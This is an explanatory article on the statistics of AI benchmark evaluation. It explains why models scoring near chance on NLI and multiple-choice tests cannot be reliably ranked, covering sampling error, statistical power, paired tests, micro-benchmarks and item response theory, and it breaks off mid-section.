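# Why benchmarks cannot rank models that score near chance, with adversarial NLI and multiple-choice tests as cases

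## Benchmarks, random guessing and the chance level

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do. Many benchmarks offer a few fixed answers to each item, one of them correct, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly. Developers report accuracy when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by it.

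People treat a difference in benchmark scores as an estimate of a difference in ability. If one model scores 71% on a reading test and another 64%, they conclude that the first reads better and expect it to do better on other texts too. When the items are so hard that the models mostly guess, that estimate becomes nearly worthless. A leaderboard still puts the models in order, but the order comes mostly from luck, from tendencies such as favouring one answer, or from accidental patterns in how people built the test. Whether this happens depends on both the test and the models, because a test that cannot separate weak models may separate stronger ones well.

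Natural language inference (NLI) is a common kind of test in which a model decides whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Suppose the text is "Marta returned two books to the library on Tuesday and took the bus home." The statement "Marta was at the library on Tuesday" follows from the text, so its label is entailment. "Marta walked home from the library" conflicts with the text, so its label is contradiction. "Marta borrowed a novel" could be true or false given the text, so its label is neutral. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is an NLI dataset whose items people wrote to fool a model.

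The other common kind is the multiple-choice test. An item might ask which of four substances is a gas at room temperature: (A) iron, (B) oxygen, (C) table salt or (D) olive oil. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, uses this four-option format. In the basic case, the model picks one option and earns a point if that option is correct. Testers have several ways of determining which option the model chose, and the method affects the score.

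Now take five invented models and an invented NLI test of 1,000 items with three labels.

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 35.0% | 1 |
| B | 342 | 34.2% | 2 |
| C | 335 | 33.5% | 3 |
| D | 329 | 32.9% | 4 |
| E | 321 | 32.1% | 5 |

A program that ignored the text and picked labels at random would get about 333 items right. The highest and lowest scores among five such programs would differ by about three and a half points on average. The gap between A and E is 2.9 points, so the table gives no evidence that any of the models can do the task, let alone that A does it better than E.

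### The chance level and the constant answer

The chance level is the expected accuracy of guessing evenly among the options. With k options and one correct answer, it equals 1/k, or 50% for two options, 33.3% for three, 25% for four and 10% for ten. The mix of correct labels does not affect it. If 80% of the items in a three-option test have the label entailment, an even guesser still gets a third of those right on average, and a third of the remaining 20%. Yauney and Mimno (2024) make this point in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* and add that 1/k is only an expectation. The number of items a guesser gets right follows a binomial distribution, with probability 1/k of success on each item. Their paper is about models that learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, and they observe that researchers often make such tasks hard on purpose, which leads to near-random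 scores.

When a test mixes items with different numbers of options, its chance level is the average of 1/k over the items, where k is the number of options for each item. A test with four options on half its items and five on the other half has a chance level of 22.5%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) uses this kind of average. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 56.71% and Claude 3.5 scored 61.53%, both well above chance. Two smaller models, Mathstral and LLaMA, scored 21.94% and 31.01%, neither significantly above chance. Although the smaller models' scores differ by nine points, neither score is good evidence that the model could do any of the exam.

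A weak model may give the same answer nearly every time instead of guessing evenly. If it always gives one answer, it scores exactly that label's share of the test. With k labels, the most common one has a share of at least 1/k, the chance level, so the baseline that matters is higher than chance when the labels are unbalanced. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected 16,000 yes/no questions, most of them from Google searches, and paired each with a Wikipedia passage. "Yes" was correct for 62.31% of the training questions, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. The paper's best model trained only on BoolQ data reached 69.6%, which is almost 20 points above the 50% chance level but only about 7 above always answering "yes". Guessing the most common answer for each topic would do no better than always answering "yes", because "yes" was more common in every topic the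 paper examined, from sports (54.5%) to fictional events (87.5%).

Test builders can remove most of this advantage by balancing the labels or shuffling the options. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests grammatical error detection with 50 correct and 50 faulty sentences in each of 30 languages, so a constant answer scores exactly 50%. Shuffling works nearly as well. In *ViSTA* (2026), a paper on models that interpret patients' measurements over time, one baseline answered all 200 test questions in each category with the letter that was most often correct in that category's training questions. It averaged 25.55% on a four-option test, against a chance level of 25%, and its scores for single categories ran from 21% to 30.5%. The baseline used no patient data, so that spread came only from where the correct letters happened to fall. It is more than three times as wide as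 the spread in the invented table.

Even on a balanced test, a model can score well without doing the task if the wording of the options gives the answer away. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) checks for this with an answer-only baseline, which picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability without seeing the question. With k options, this baseline should ideally score close to 1/k. If it scores well above that, part of every model's score may come from surface cues.

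### Near chance, near zero, below chance and near the ceiling

A score is near chance when it is so close to the chance level that sampling error, the random variation that comes from using a limited number of items, covers most of the distance between them. A simple model of guessing shows how little such a score contains. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

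accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)/k.

For Model A, with 35% on three options, this gives *a* = 0.025. That means the model solved 25 of the 1,000 items, guessed on the other 975, and got 325 of those guesses right, so about 93% of its correct answers were luck. Real models do not always either solve an item or guess blindly, since they may rule out one option and guess between the other two, but the proportion is roughly right. It is also impossible to tell from the 350 correct answers alone which 25 the model solved.

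Scores near zero on a free-response test are more informative than scores near chance on a multiple-choice test, although they look worse. Guessing rarely produces a correct answer when the model has to write it itself, so a model with 30 correct answers out of 1,000 must have worked out or remembered nearly all 30. Random error is also smaller near zero. On 1,000 items, a gap between 1% and 3% is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of the random error in a measured figure), while a gap between 34% and 36% is slightly smaller than its standard error.

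Free-response tests fail to distinguish between test-takers when many of them score exactly zero. This is the floor effect, the loss of information when a test is too hard and scores pile up at its lower limit. The idea comes from psychological testing. Many preschool children given an IQ test designed for adults will score at or near the minimum, however much they differ. School assessments have the same problem. SCOPE's *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments* considers a country where 40% of learners score zero. Officials there could not distinguish degrees of low performance within that group, and would have trouble telling whether a programme to help them was working.

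In education, the usual remedy is an easier test. Raffeld (1980), in *Discussion*, recommended moving pupils who score at or below the mean chance score to a different test level. He reasoned that repeated failure reduces motivation. That concern hardly applies to language models, but the loss of information applies to them too. TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science, added a version with more easy items in 2015, which greatly reduced its floor effects, according to *Floor effects and the comparability of developing country student test scores*.

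The floor is harder to spot on a multiple-choice test because it is at the chance level rather than at zero. When 40% of pupils score zero, the problem is obvious. If the same pupils guessed every answer on a four-option test, their scores would scatter around 25% and look like an ordinary ranking of weak pupils.

Because scores scatter in this way, a result slightly below chance usually means nothing; Models D and E are simply a little unlucky. A result far below chance on a large test is another thing, since blind guessing would almost never produce it. The model must be picking wrong answers systematically. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this happening during training. Their task presents sentences such as "After Lena and Omar arrived, Omar handed the keys to", where the right continuation is the name that has appeared once (Lena), and scores the model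 on which of the two names it prefers. A small model from the Pythia family, whose developers released copies saved throughout training, started near 50%, fell to 31.7%, and ended close to 100%. Nine further training runs, with changes to the random seed, the data order or the starting parameters, all dipped below chance too, to an average low of 27.7%. Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to parts of the network that copy the repeated name and that become active before other parts learn to suppress it. A model in this state carries a good deal of information about the answers. Anyone who reversed its choices at the low point would score 68.3%. (With three or more options a reliable error helps less, as it only rules out one of them.)

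Item selection can also push scores below chance. For the grammar test, Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences and keep those that at least two models on a fixed panel got wrong. They then scored 53 models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1 and is 0 at chance. With each model at its best setting, 29 of the 53 scored at or below chance, and the median was −0.02. Qwen 3-235B had the lowest average, −0.34; it was not on the panel but apparently fails on similar sentences. A low rank on this test therefore partly reflects resemblance to the panel. Models near chance on the benchmark can still find grammatical errors, since they reached 0.68 to 0.94 on sentences that the linguists had checked but had not selected for difficulty. The benchmark does separate the best model, at 0.36, from the worst, but Burkert and colleagues advise against ranking models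 on gaps smaller than about 0.05, and much of the middle of the field lies that close together.

A test also fails to rank models when they get nearly everything right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied this across 60 language benchmarks, including ANLI and MMLU. It calls a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed on it, and stagnated when the leading models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near a ceiling. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with free-form answers, it lists a best score of 6.9% in the benchmark's launch paper and scores of 98.2% to 99.2% for the current top five models.

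Akhtar and colleagues calculate their saturation index by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, giving R, and then taking exp(−R²). The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 show high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more). These counts depend heavily on the decision to replace the number of items with its square root, which is meant to stop very large tests from dominating but inflates the standard error. MATH-500 scores 0.92; with the ordinary standard error it would score about 0.14, although its one-point gap would still fall within the usual margin of two standard errors. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed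 (a rank correlation of 0.92), so it is safer to rely on that order than on the figure of 29.

The index also measures only how tightly the leading scores cluster, regardless of how high they are. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets 0.99 with its top models at about 79%, and the five invented models at 32% to 35% would get 0.94. Akhtar and colleagues state that a tight cluster at a low level does not mean that models have solved the task, and that the benchmark may separate models again when better ones arrive.

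## Why small differences near chance are lost in sampling error

Suppose two models take a three-option test of 1,200 items. One can solve 3% of the items and the other 6%, and both pick at random on the rest. The second model can solve twice as many items, but it will score higher only about 85% of the time, and a standard significance test will detect the gap only about 17% of the time.

These figures follow from the guessing formula in the previous section. With *c* for the chance level and *s* for the share of items a model knows, the expected accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*. Knowledge adds less than *s* to the score, because the model would have guessed some of those items correctly anyway. With three options, the two models have expected scores of 35.3% and 37.3%. A gap of three points in knowledge becomes a gap of two points in accuracy. (With two options it would be 1.5 points, and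 with ten options 2.7.)

The sampling error is about as large as that gap. A score on *n* independent items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the expected accuracy. On 1,200 items, this is 1.38 points for the weaker model and 1.40 for the stronger one. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.0 points. With a true gap of about the same size, the weaker model scores higher in about 15% of runs. If a third model that guesses at random takes the same test, the scores rank all three correctly about 70% of the time.

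A significance test requires more than a higher score. By convention, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by that much only 5% of the time. Here the threshold is 3.8 points, nearly twice the true gap. The test's power, which is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, is about 17% for these two models.

### How many items it would take

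Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. The number of items needed to reach it for a true gap of δ is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²,

where 0.84 is the value of the normal distribution that corresponds to 80% power. For the two models above, the formula gives about 9,100 items. Because the gap enters as a square, half the gap needs four times the items, so separating a model that knows 3% from one that knows 4.5% would take about 36,000.

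Solving the same formula for the difference gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually detect. For 1,200 three-option items and models near chance, this effect is about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy. The test could reliably distinguish the model that knows 3% of the answers from another model only if the other knows more than 11%.

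The sampling error of a score depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is accuracy, and is largest at 50% accuracy, whatever the number of options. On 1,200 items, the standard error of a single score is 1.25 points at 25% accuracy, 1.36 at 33.3%, 1.44 at 50% and 1.03 at 85%. A near-chance score on a three-option or four-option test is therefore slightly less noisy than a score of 50%, contrary to the common explanation that guessing makes scores unusually noisy.

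Models near chance differ little in their true scores. If every model on a leaderboard can answer between 0% and 6% of the items without guessing, their true scores all lie within four points of each other. If the models are spread evenly over that range, sampling error accounts for about 59% of the variance in their scores on 1,200 items. If the range were 0% to 30%, sampling error would account for about 6%, although each score would be about as noisy.

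Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe two such distortions in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, which argued that research on language models had largely ignored power. When the true gap is small compared with the error, only an unusually large observed gap can reach significance, so significant results exaggerate the true difference. Some also put the worse model ahead. For the two models above, the gaps that reach significance average about 4.9 points, roughly two and a half times the true gap.

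### Comparing the models item by item

The standard error of 2.0 points is calculated as if the two models had taken separate tests, but they answered the same items. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the models on each item and estimating how much the average difference would vary from test to test. The difference is zero where both models are right or both are wrong. If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, much of the random variation from the choice of items affects both equally and cancels out.

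McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong scores. It compares *n*₁, the number of items only the first model got right, with *n*₂, the number only the second got right, and leaves out items that both got right or both got wrong. If the models are equally good, *n*₁ and *n*₂ should be about equal. The test statistic is (*n*₁ − *n*₂)²/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84.

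The result depends heavily on how often the models disagree. Two other models with expected scores of 85% and 87% might have the same outcome on 90% of items. In a typical run on 1,200 items, only the better model would be right on 72 items and only the weaker one on 48. That difference of 24 items, or two points, gives a statistic of 4.8, which is significant. The near-chance models also differ by 24 items in a typical run, but each is right alone on far more items, about 289 and 265, so their statistic is 1.04, far from significant.

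| | Near chance | Well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | 35.3% and 37.3% | 85% and 87% |
| Items with different outcomes | about 46% | 10% |
| Standard error of the gap, 1,200 items | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Better model scores higher | 85% of runs | 99% of runs |
| Power | 17% | 59% |
| Items needed for 80% power | about 9,100 | about 2,000 |

The pair at 85% and 87% follows an example that Card and colleagues simulated. With 500 items, they estimated that the power was about 25% and that a significant result would exaggerate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80%.

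Pairing barely reduces the standard error when both models score near chance. Suppose two models guess independently among three options on every item. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, and the reverse is equally likely. Their outcomes therefore differ on 4/9 of the items, about 44%, and the paired standard error equals the unpaired one. Pairing helps only slightly when the models can answer a few items without guessing. Even if the model that can do this for 6% of items can do it for every item the other model can, pairing reduces the standard error of their gap only from 1.96 to 1.91 points.

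Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much pairing, or comparing two models on the same items, reduces the variance of the gap between their scores. The reduction is twice the covariance of the models' expected scores on each item, divided by the number of items, so pairing helps more when the same items are easy or hard for both models. A model that guesses evenly among three labels has an expected score of one third on every item. Because that score doesn't vary, its covariance with another model's expected scores is zero. The reduction is therefore close to zero near chance, though Miller's advice to use this "free" reduction wherever practicable is sound in general.

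Rules of thumb based on stronger models can therefore suggest too few questions for models near chance. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point gap with 80% power, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. His example assumes that expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, that they correlate at 0.5 between the two models, and that the score has no random part. Detecting the same gap near chance takes about 4,000 questions when each has three options and is scored right or wrong.

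Another shortcut, from Wang's (2025) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is to use the standard error of one model's score as the paired standard error of the gap between two models. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the two standard errors are usually about the same. For models that guess independently, however, the gap's standard error is larger by a factor of √2. On 1,200 near-chance items, the shortcut would give 1.4 points when the true figure is about 2.0.

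Card and colleagues applied the paired analysis to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They collected 14 papers that reported GLUE results and used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often such models agree. For MRPC, a test of 1,725 items, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points, while the papers that claimed progress on it reported an average gain of 0.63 points. Across all the tests, they estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test.

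MNLI, a three-label NLI test in GLUE, has 9,796 items in its main test set. The best model scored 91.6%, and the estimated minimum detectable effect was 0.67 points. For two models near chance on a test of the same size and format, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.9 points. The MNLI figure is low because strong models agree on most items, so it does not apply to weak models.

### Agreement that comes from answer habits

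Two near-chance models sometimes agree much more often than independent guessers would. This can result from shared answer habits as well as shared ability. In the extreme case, two models that answer "neutral" to every item agree on all of them without using the text.

A milder bias toward one label has a similar effect. Suppose two models independently answer "neutral" 80% of the time and each of the other labels 10% of the time, regardless of the item. Each still has an expected score of 33.3% on a balanced test. But they are both right or both wrong on 77% of items, compared with 56% for models that guess each label equally often, because both tend to be right when "neutral" is correct and wrong when it isn't.

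This makes the paired standard error smaller, so a paired test can detect smaller gaps. But on a benchmark with uneven labels, the gap may come from one model choosing the common label slightly more often than the other. McNemar's test cannot distinguish that from a difference in ability. A significant result means only that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which items were sampled.

### Asking each question several times

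If most of the error comes from guessing, repeating the questions might average it out. For models whose answers vary, Miller recommends asking each question *K* times and using its average score, which divides the random part of the variance by *K*.

If models guess independently and uniformly at random each time, asking each item ten times would raise the power to distinguish a model that knows 3% of the items from one that knows 6% from 17% to about 69%. About 1,600 items would then be enough for 80% power. This would take more computation, because each model would have to give 16,000 answers, compared with 9,100 when each item is asked once.

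Many models, however, give the same answer each time they are asked a question. Testers often set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. At that setting, a model that assigns 34% to one option and 33% to each of the other two will always choose the first, even though it barely favors it, so asking again adds no information.

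Lowering the temperature therefore makes a score repeatable without making it a more accurate measure of ability. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature zero, each probability becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variance from randomly sampled answers but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but at 0.8 most of it came from the models giving different answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions.

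### Rankings of more than two models

A leaderboard with *K* models contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and each additional pair tested is another chance for a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to comparisons of several models. In a simulation of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, ordinary tests of all six pairs found at least one statistically significant difference in 19% of runs. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

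Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power, which is already low when models score near chance. If the models that know the answers to 3% and 6% of the items are two of five on a leaderboard, there are ten pairs to compare, and the correction lowers the power to detect the gap between these two on 1,200 items from 17% to about 4%.

Mandujano Reyes also analysed six real models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their scores ran from 23.8% to 29.1%, which is low but well above chance, since most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical gap from about 1.6 to 1.3 points, because these models did tend to get the same questions right. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, with or without pairing, and three did after it. One of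 those three narrowly missed significance under a different but equally defensible analysis, with a *p*-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. The data therefore support only a few comparisons between models some distance apart in the ranking, not a full ordering of the six.

Sampling error also obscures differences between stronger models, though to a lesser extent. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

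Publishing the minimum detectable effect would help readers judge such rankings. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes a table of these values, calculated from paired comparisons of nine models. The values range from 0.008 to 0.087, so a gap of 0.03 would be easy to detect on some of the tests and too small to detect reliably on others. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends stating the value when researchers compare a model with a copy compressed to use less memory, and argues that such comparisons routinely lack statistical power.

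### What scoring the full dataset settles

Running the models on all 1,200 items shows exactly which one got more right in that run. But people usually want to know which model is better at the task, and sampling error still affects that comparison because the dataset is a sample of the questions its builders could have written. Miller makes this explicit by treating the items as draws from a large, unseen "super-population" of questions.

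If a tester uses a random 300 of the 1,200 items to score the model that can answer 3% of them without guessing, the result estimates its score on the full set with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Scoring all 1,200 items removes that error. The full score still has a standard error of 1.4 points as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind, and only more questions can reduce it.

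Wang gives the example of 100 true/false questions, of which one model answers 50 correctly and another 52. The standard deviation of the number correct is 5, more than twice the gap between the models. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, the second is not reliably better, because another equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang allows an exception for tests meant to measure performance on a particular set of questions, such as a driving test with a published list of questions.

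When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the number of items overstates the amount of evidence. Miller found that correcting for this on two reading tests made the standard error three times larger on DROP but only 10% larger on RACE-H. The correction should matter little for models that only guess, because their luck on one question doesn't affect the next. It should matter more as models begin to understand some passages and not others.

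Near chance, two models may change order when a tester runs them again on the same dataset. If the models that know 3% and 6% of the answers guess afresh each time, two complete runs on the same 1,200 items will put them in the same order only about three times in four, compared with half the time for two models of equal ability. A model that always gives the same answers can still change them when a tester rewords the prompt or changes the format, and where it was only guessing, it has no knowledge to keep its answer the same.

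Adding more items does not remove an error that affects the whole run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied this for systems in which a language model grades text. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of grading model and the wording of the prompt. The usual confidence intervals also became less trustworthy as the dataset grew, because extra items made them narrower without reducing the error from those choices. These percentages do not apply to multiple-choice tests, but the mechanism is the same when a tester scores a whole dataset with a single prompt.

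Training adds another source of variation. Testing two finished models only partly shows whether one training method is better than another, because either method might have produced a better or worse model with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Card and colleagues set this question aside because papers rarely reported enough about it. Wang later compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, while on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fewer did. So a gap between two models can persist on new questions and still be no evidence that one training method is better. Near chance, a seed effect of a point or two could be as large as the whole range of true scores.

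### Small subsets that reproduce the full ranking

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so several methods try to get the same ranking from a few items. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 to 30 items. The method starts with source models that have already answered every item, and records the probability each model gave to each correct answer. If models that do well on one item also tend to do well on another, the two items are partly redundant. The method groups items by these correlations and picks one representative, an anchor point, from each group. A new model answers only the anchor points, and its score is a weighted average of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers, with larger groups counting for more.

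Vivek and colleagues judged the method by how closely its ranking matched the ranking on the full dataset. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On six GLUE tests, with 10 source models and 77 models to rank, tau averaged over subset sizes was 0.61 for the method and 0.53 for randomly chosen items.

When models score near chance, the full-dataset ranking that a subset is supposed to reproduce is itself mostly noise. Among the example models that know between 0% and 6% of the answers, sampling error made up about 59% of the variance in scores on all 1,200 items. A subset that matched the full ranking perfectly would reproduce that error, and would rank the model that knows 6% of the answers above the one that knows 3% only 85% of the time. A high Kendall's tau would not reveal the problem, because it measures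 only agreement with the full ranking.

Selecting anchor points also becomes unreliable when models guess. The method relies on items that models tend to get right or wrong together, but if the models guess independently, any such pattern among the source models is accidental. If the models share a habit, such as favouring option A, their results on items with the answer A will correlate, and the method may pick anchor points that measure that habit.

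Results on MMLU fit this account, though they don't prove it. Vivek and colleagues took 14 models, used seven as sources and ranked the other seven on six subjects. Anchor Points scored 0.71 on clinical knowledge. On Global Facts, which asks for obscure statistics, it scored 0.15, against 0.25 for random items. Vivek and colleagues suggest that the answers are rare in training data and that seven source models were too few to learn reliable correlations. Some of the 14 models were very small (one had 125 million parameters), so near-chance scores may also have contributed to the low result.

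Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before subsets chosen by Anchor Points and similar methods put them in the same order at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no method achieved this for models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, 51% of the pairs among 32 models of similar size were unlikely to keep their order. With about 250 items or more, choosing items at random worked about as well as the specialised methods.

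The study also included GPQA, a four-option science test on which its models scored between 21% and 45%, so some were at chance. With 10 items, Anchor Points reached a rank correlation of 0.43 on GPQA, compared with 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, where scores ran from 25% to 75%. The smallest gap it could reliably reproduce was about six points on both tests. The correlation was probably lower on GPQA because more of the models scored within six points of each other.

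With 200 items from GPQA, every method could reproduce gaps of two points or less. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 200 items made up most of the set they were meant to represent. GPQA has 448 items, and Yauney and colleagues split each benchmark in half, which left 224. On 224 items, the gap between two models that score about 30% has a standard error of up to four points if their answers are independent, so the larger set could not itself establish the differences that the subset reproduced.

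*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents Model Selector, a method for choosing which items people should label to find the best of many models. The best model is defined as the one with the highest accuracy once all the items have labels. That definition suits the method's purpose, which is to pick a model to label the rest of the same collection, but it gives much weaker grounds for saying that the chosen model is better at the task. The smallest dataset in the experiments, WNLI, has 71 items, so one item is worth 1.4 points, while a score near 50% has a standard error of 5.9 points.

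## Questions too hard for the models being compared

On hard items, a given difference in ability produces a very small gap in accuracy, which can be calculated with item response theory (IRT). Telling apart the two example models, which know 3% and 6% of the answers, takes about 9,100 three-option items. About 240 would be enough to tell the same models apart on easier items, where each knew roughly half the answers.

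### How much one item reveals about ability

IRT comes from educational testing. It is a family of statistical models that link a test-taker's ability to the probability of answering each item correctly. The three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, is

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *θ* is the test-taker's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply *P* rises with ability. The guessing parameter *c* is the probability that a test-taker of very low ability gets the item right, and is usually close to chance.

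The equation is the guessing formula used earlier, with 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) in place of *s*, the share of items a model knows. A model whose ability equals the items' difficulty knows half the answers. With *a* = 1, each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of knowing an answer by about 2.7. If all the items are equally hard, the models that know 3% and 6% of the answers are about 0.7 units apart. On items with a difficulty midway between their abilities, the same two models would be expected to score about 61% and 73%, a gap of 12 points instead of 2.

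The amount an item contributes to measuring ability is its information. *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, a textbook, defines information as the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate, so the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the information. The information in a whole test is the sum over its items. In the three-parameter model, one item carries

*I* = *a*² × (*Q*/*P*) × ((*P* − *c*)/(1 − *c*))², where *Q* = 1 − *P*.

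An item's information is the squared slope of the curve for *P*, the probability of a correct answer, divided by *P* × *Q*, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, where *Q* is 1 − *P*. An item is informative when a small increase in ability raises *P* a lot and luck has little effect on the result.

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 1/3, a model whose ability matches the item has a *P* of 2/3, and the information is 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.125. For a model three units below the item's difficulty, *P* is 0.365, *Q*/*P* is 1.74 and the last term before squaring is 0.047, so the information is about 0.004. About 32 such items give as much information as one matched item. Nearly all of the loss comes from the smaller slope of accuracy against ability. An extra unit of ability adds about 17 points of accuracy at the matched item's slope and only 3 points at the hard item's, while the variance of a single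 answer is almost the same (0.22 and 0.23).

A model in that position knows 4.7% of the answers, which puts it between the two example models. A test of 1,200 such items estimates its ability with a standard error of 0.46 units, compared with 0.08 for 1,200 matched items. That is about as precise as a test of 38 matched items.

| Ability minus difficulty | Probability correct, three options | Information, three options | Information, written answer |
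|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 36.5% | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| −2 | 41.3% | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| −1 | 51.3% | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 66.7% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| +1 | 82.1% | 0.117 | 0.197 |
| +2 | 92.1% | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| +3 | 96.8% | 0.030 | 0.045 |

The last column sets *c* to zero, as for a question that a model can hardly get right by guessing. An item three units too hard is then exactly as informative as one three units too easy, and it takes five or six of either to replace one matched item. Guessing among three options removes about a third of the information from the too-easy item and 91% from the too-hard item. Increasing the options from three to ten reduces the number of too-hard items needed to replace one matched item from 32 to about 15.

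An exercise in the textbook has five fairly hard multiple-choice items whose guessing parameters add up to 1.2. The expected score levels out just above 1.2 for weak test-takers. It rises only from about 1.3 to 1.9 out of 5 between abilities of −3 and 0, so the test is useful mainly for strong test-takers.

Two assumptions limit how far these figures apply to language models. The first is that *P* never falls below *c*, so the curve cannot describe a language model that systematically picks wrong answers. The second is that a single ability governs every item. If easier items require a different skill, 240 of them may separate the two models very well without showing which is better at the hard task.

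### The best difficulty for a multiple-choice item

Lord (1952), in *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests*, calculated the reliability of hypothetical multiple-choice tests, meaning how consistently their scores reflect the ability they measure. Reliability was highest when the items were similar in difficulty and the percentage answered correctly was somewhat above the midpoint between chance and 100%. Lord had concluded in the preceding report, *An Investigation of the Relation of the Reliability of Multiple Choice Tests* (1951), that many existing tests could probably be improved by making them easier on average and narrowing their range of difficulty.

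The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors, credits Lord with specific targets. The ideal share of correct answers is 85% for two options, 77% for three, 74% for four and 70% for five. The halfway points are 75%, 67%, 62.5% and 60%. The three-parameter model gives a similar answer for three options, with information at its highest when the test-taker has a 73% chance of success. (The two figures need not agree exactly, because reliability depends on a whole group of test-takers and information on one level of ability.)

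The ideal score is above the midpoint between chance and 100% because lucky guesses make up a smaller share of a higher score. On three-option items, lucky guesses account for a quarter of a model's correct answers when it scores two thirds, about 15% when it scores 77%, and 87% when it scores 36.5%.

Lord's advice to keep difficulty in a narrow range suits a group of similar ability. A public leaderboard may include models of very different sizes, and a test that is ideal for the middle of the field could leave the smallest models near chance and the largest near 100%. For a general-purpose test, *The Basics of Item Response Theory* recommends roughly equal information at every level of ability. For a scholarship exam, it recommends a peak at the level that separates winners from losers. A benchmark builder has to make the same choice. The University of Washington guide warns instructors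 that item statistics depend on which students took the test. (Choosing benchmark items by such statistics has also reduced noise less in practice than the theory would suggest.)

### Difficulty and discrimination in real benchmarks

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, fitted the three-parameter model to 29 English language datasets. They used 18 language models, including 12 small ones trained on limited amounts of text to ensure that some were weak. They tested each model at five points during its training on each dataset, which gave 90 answers per item.

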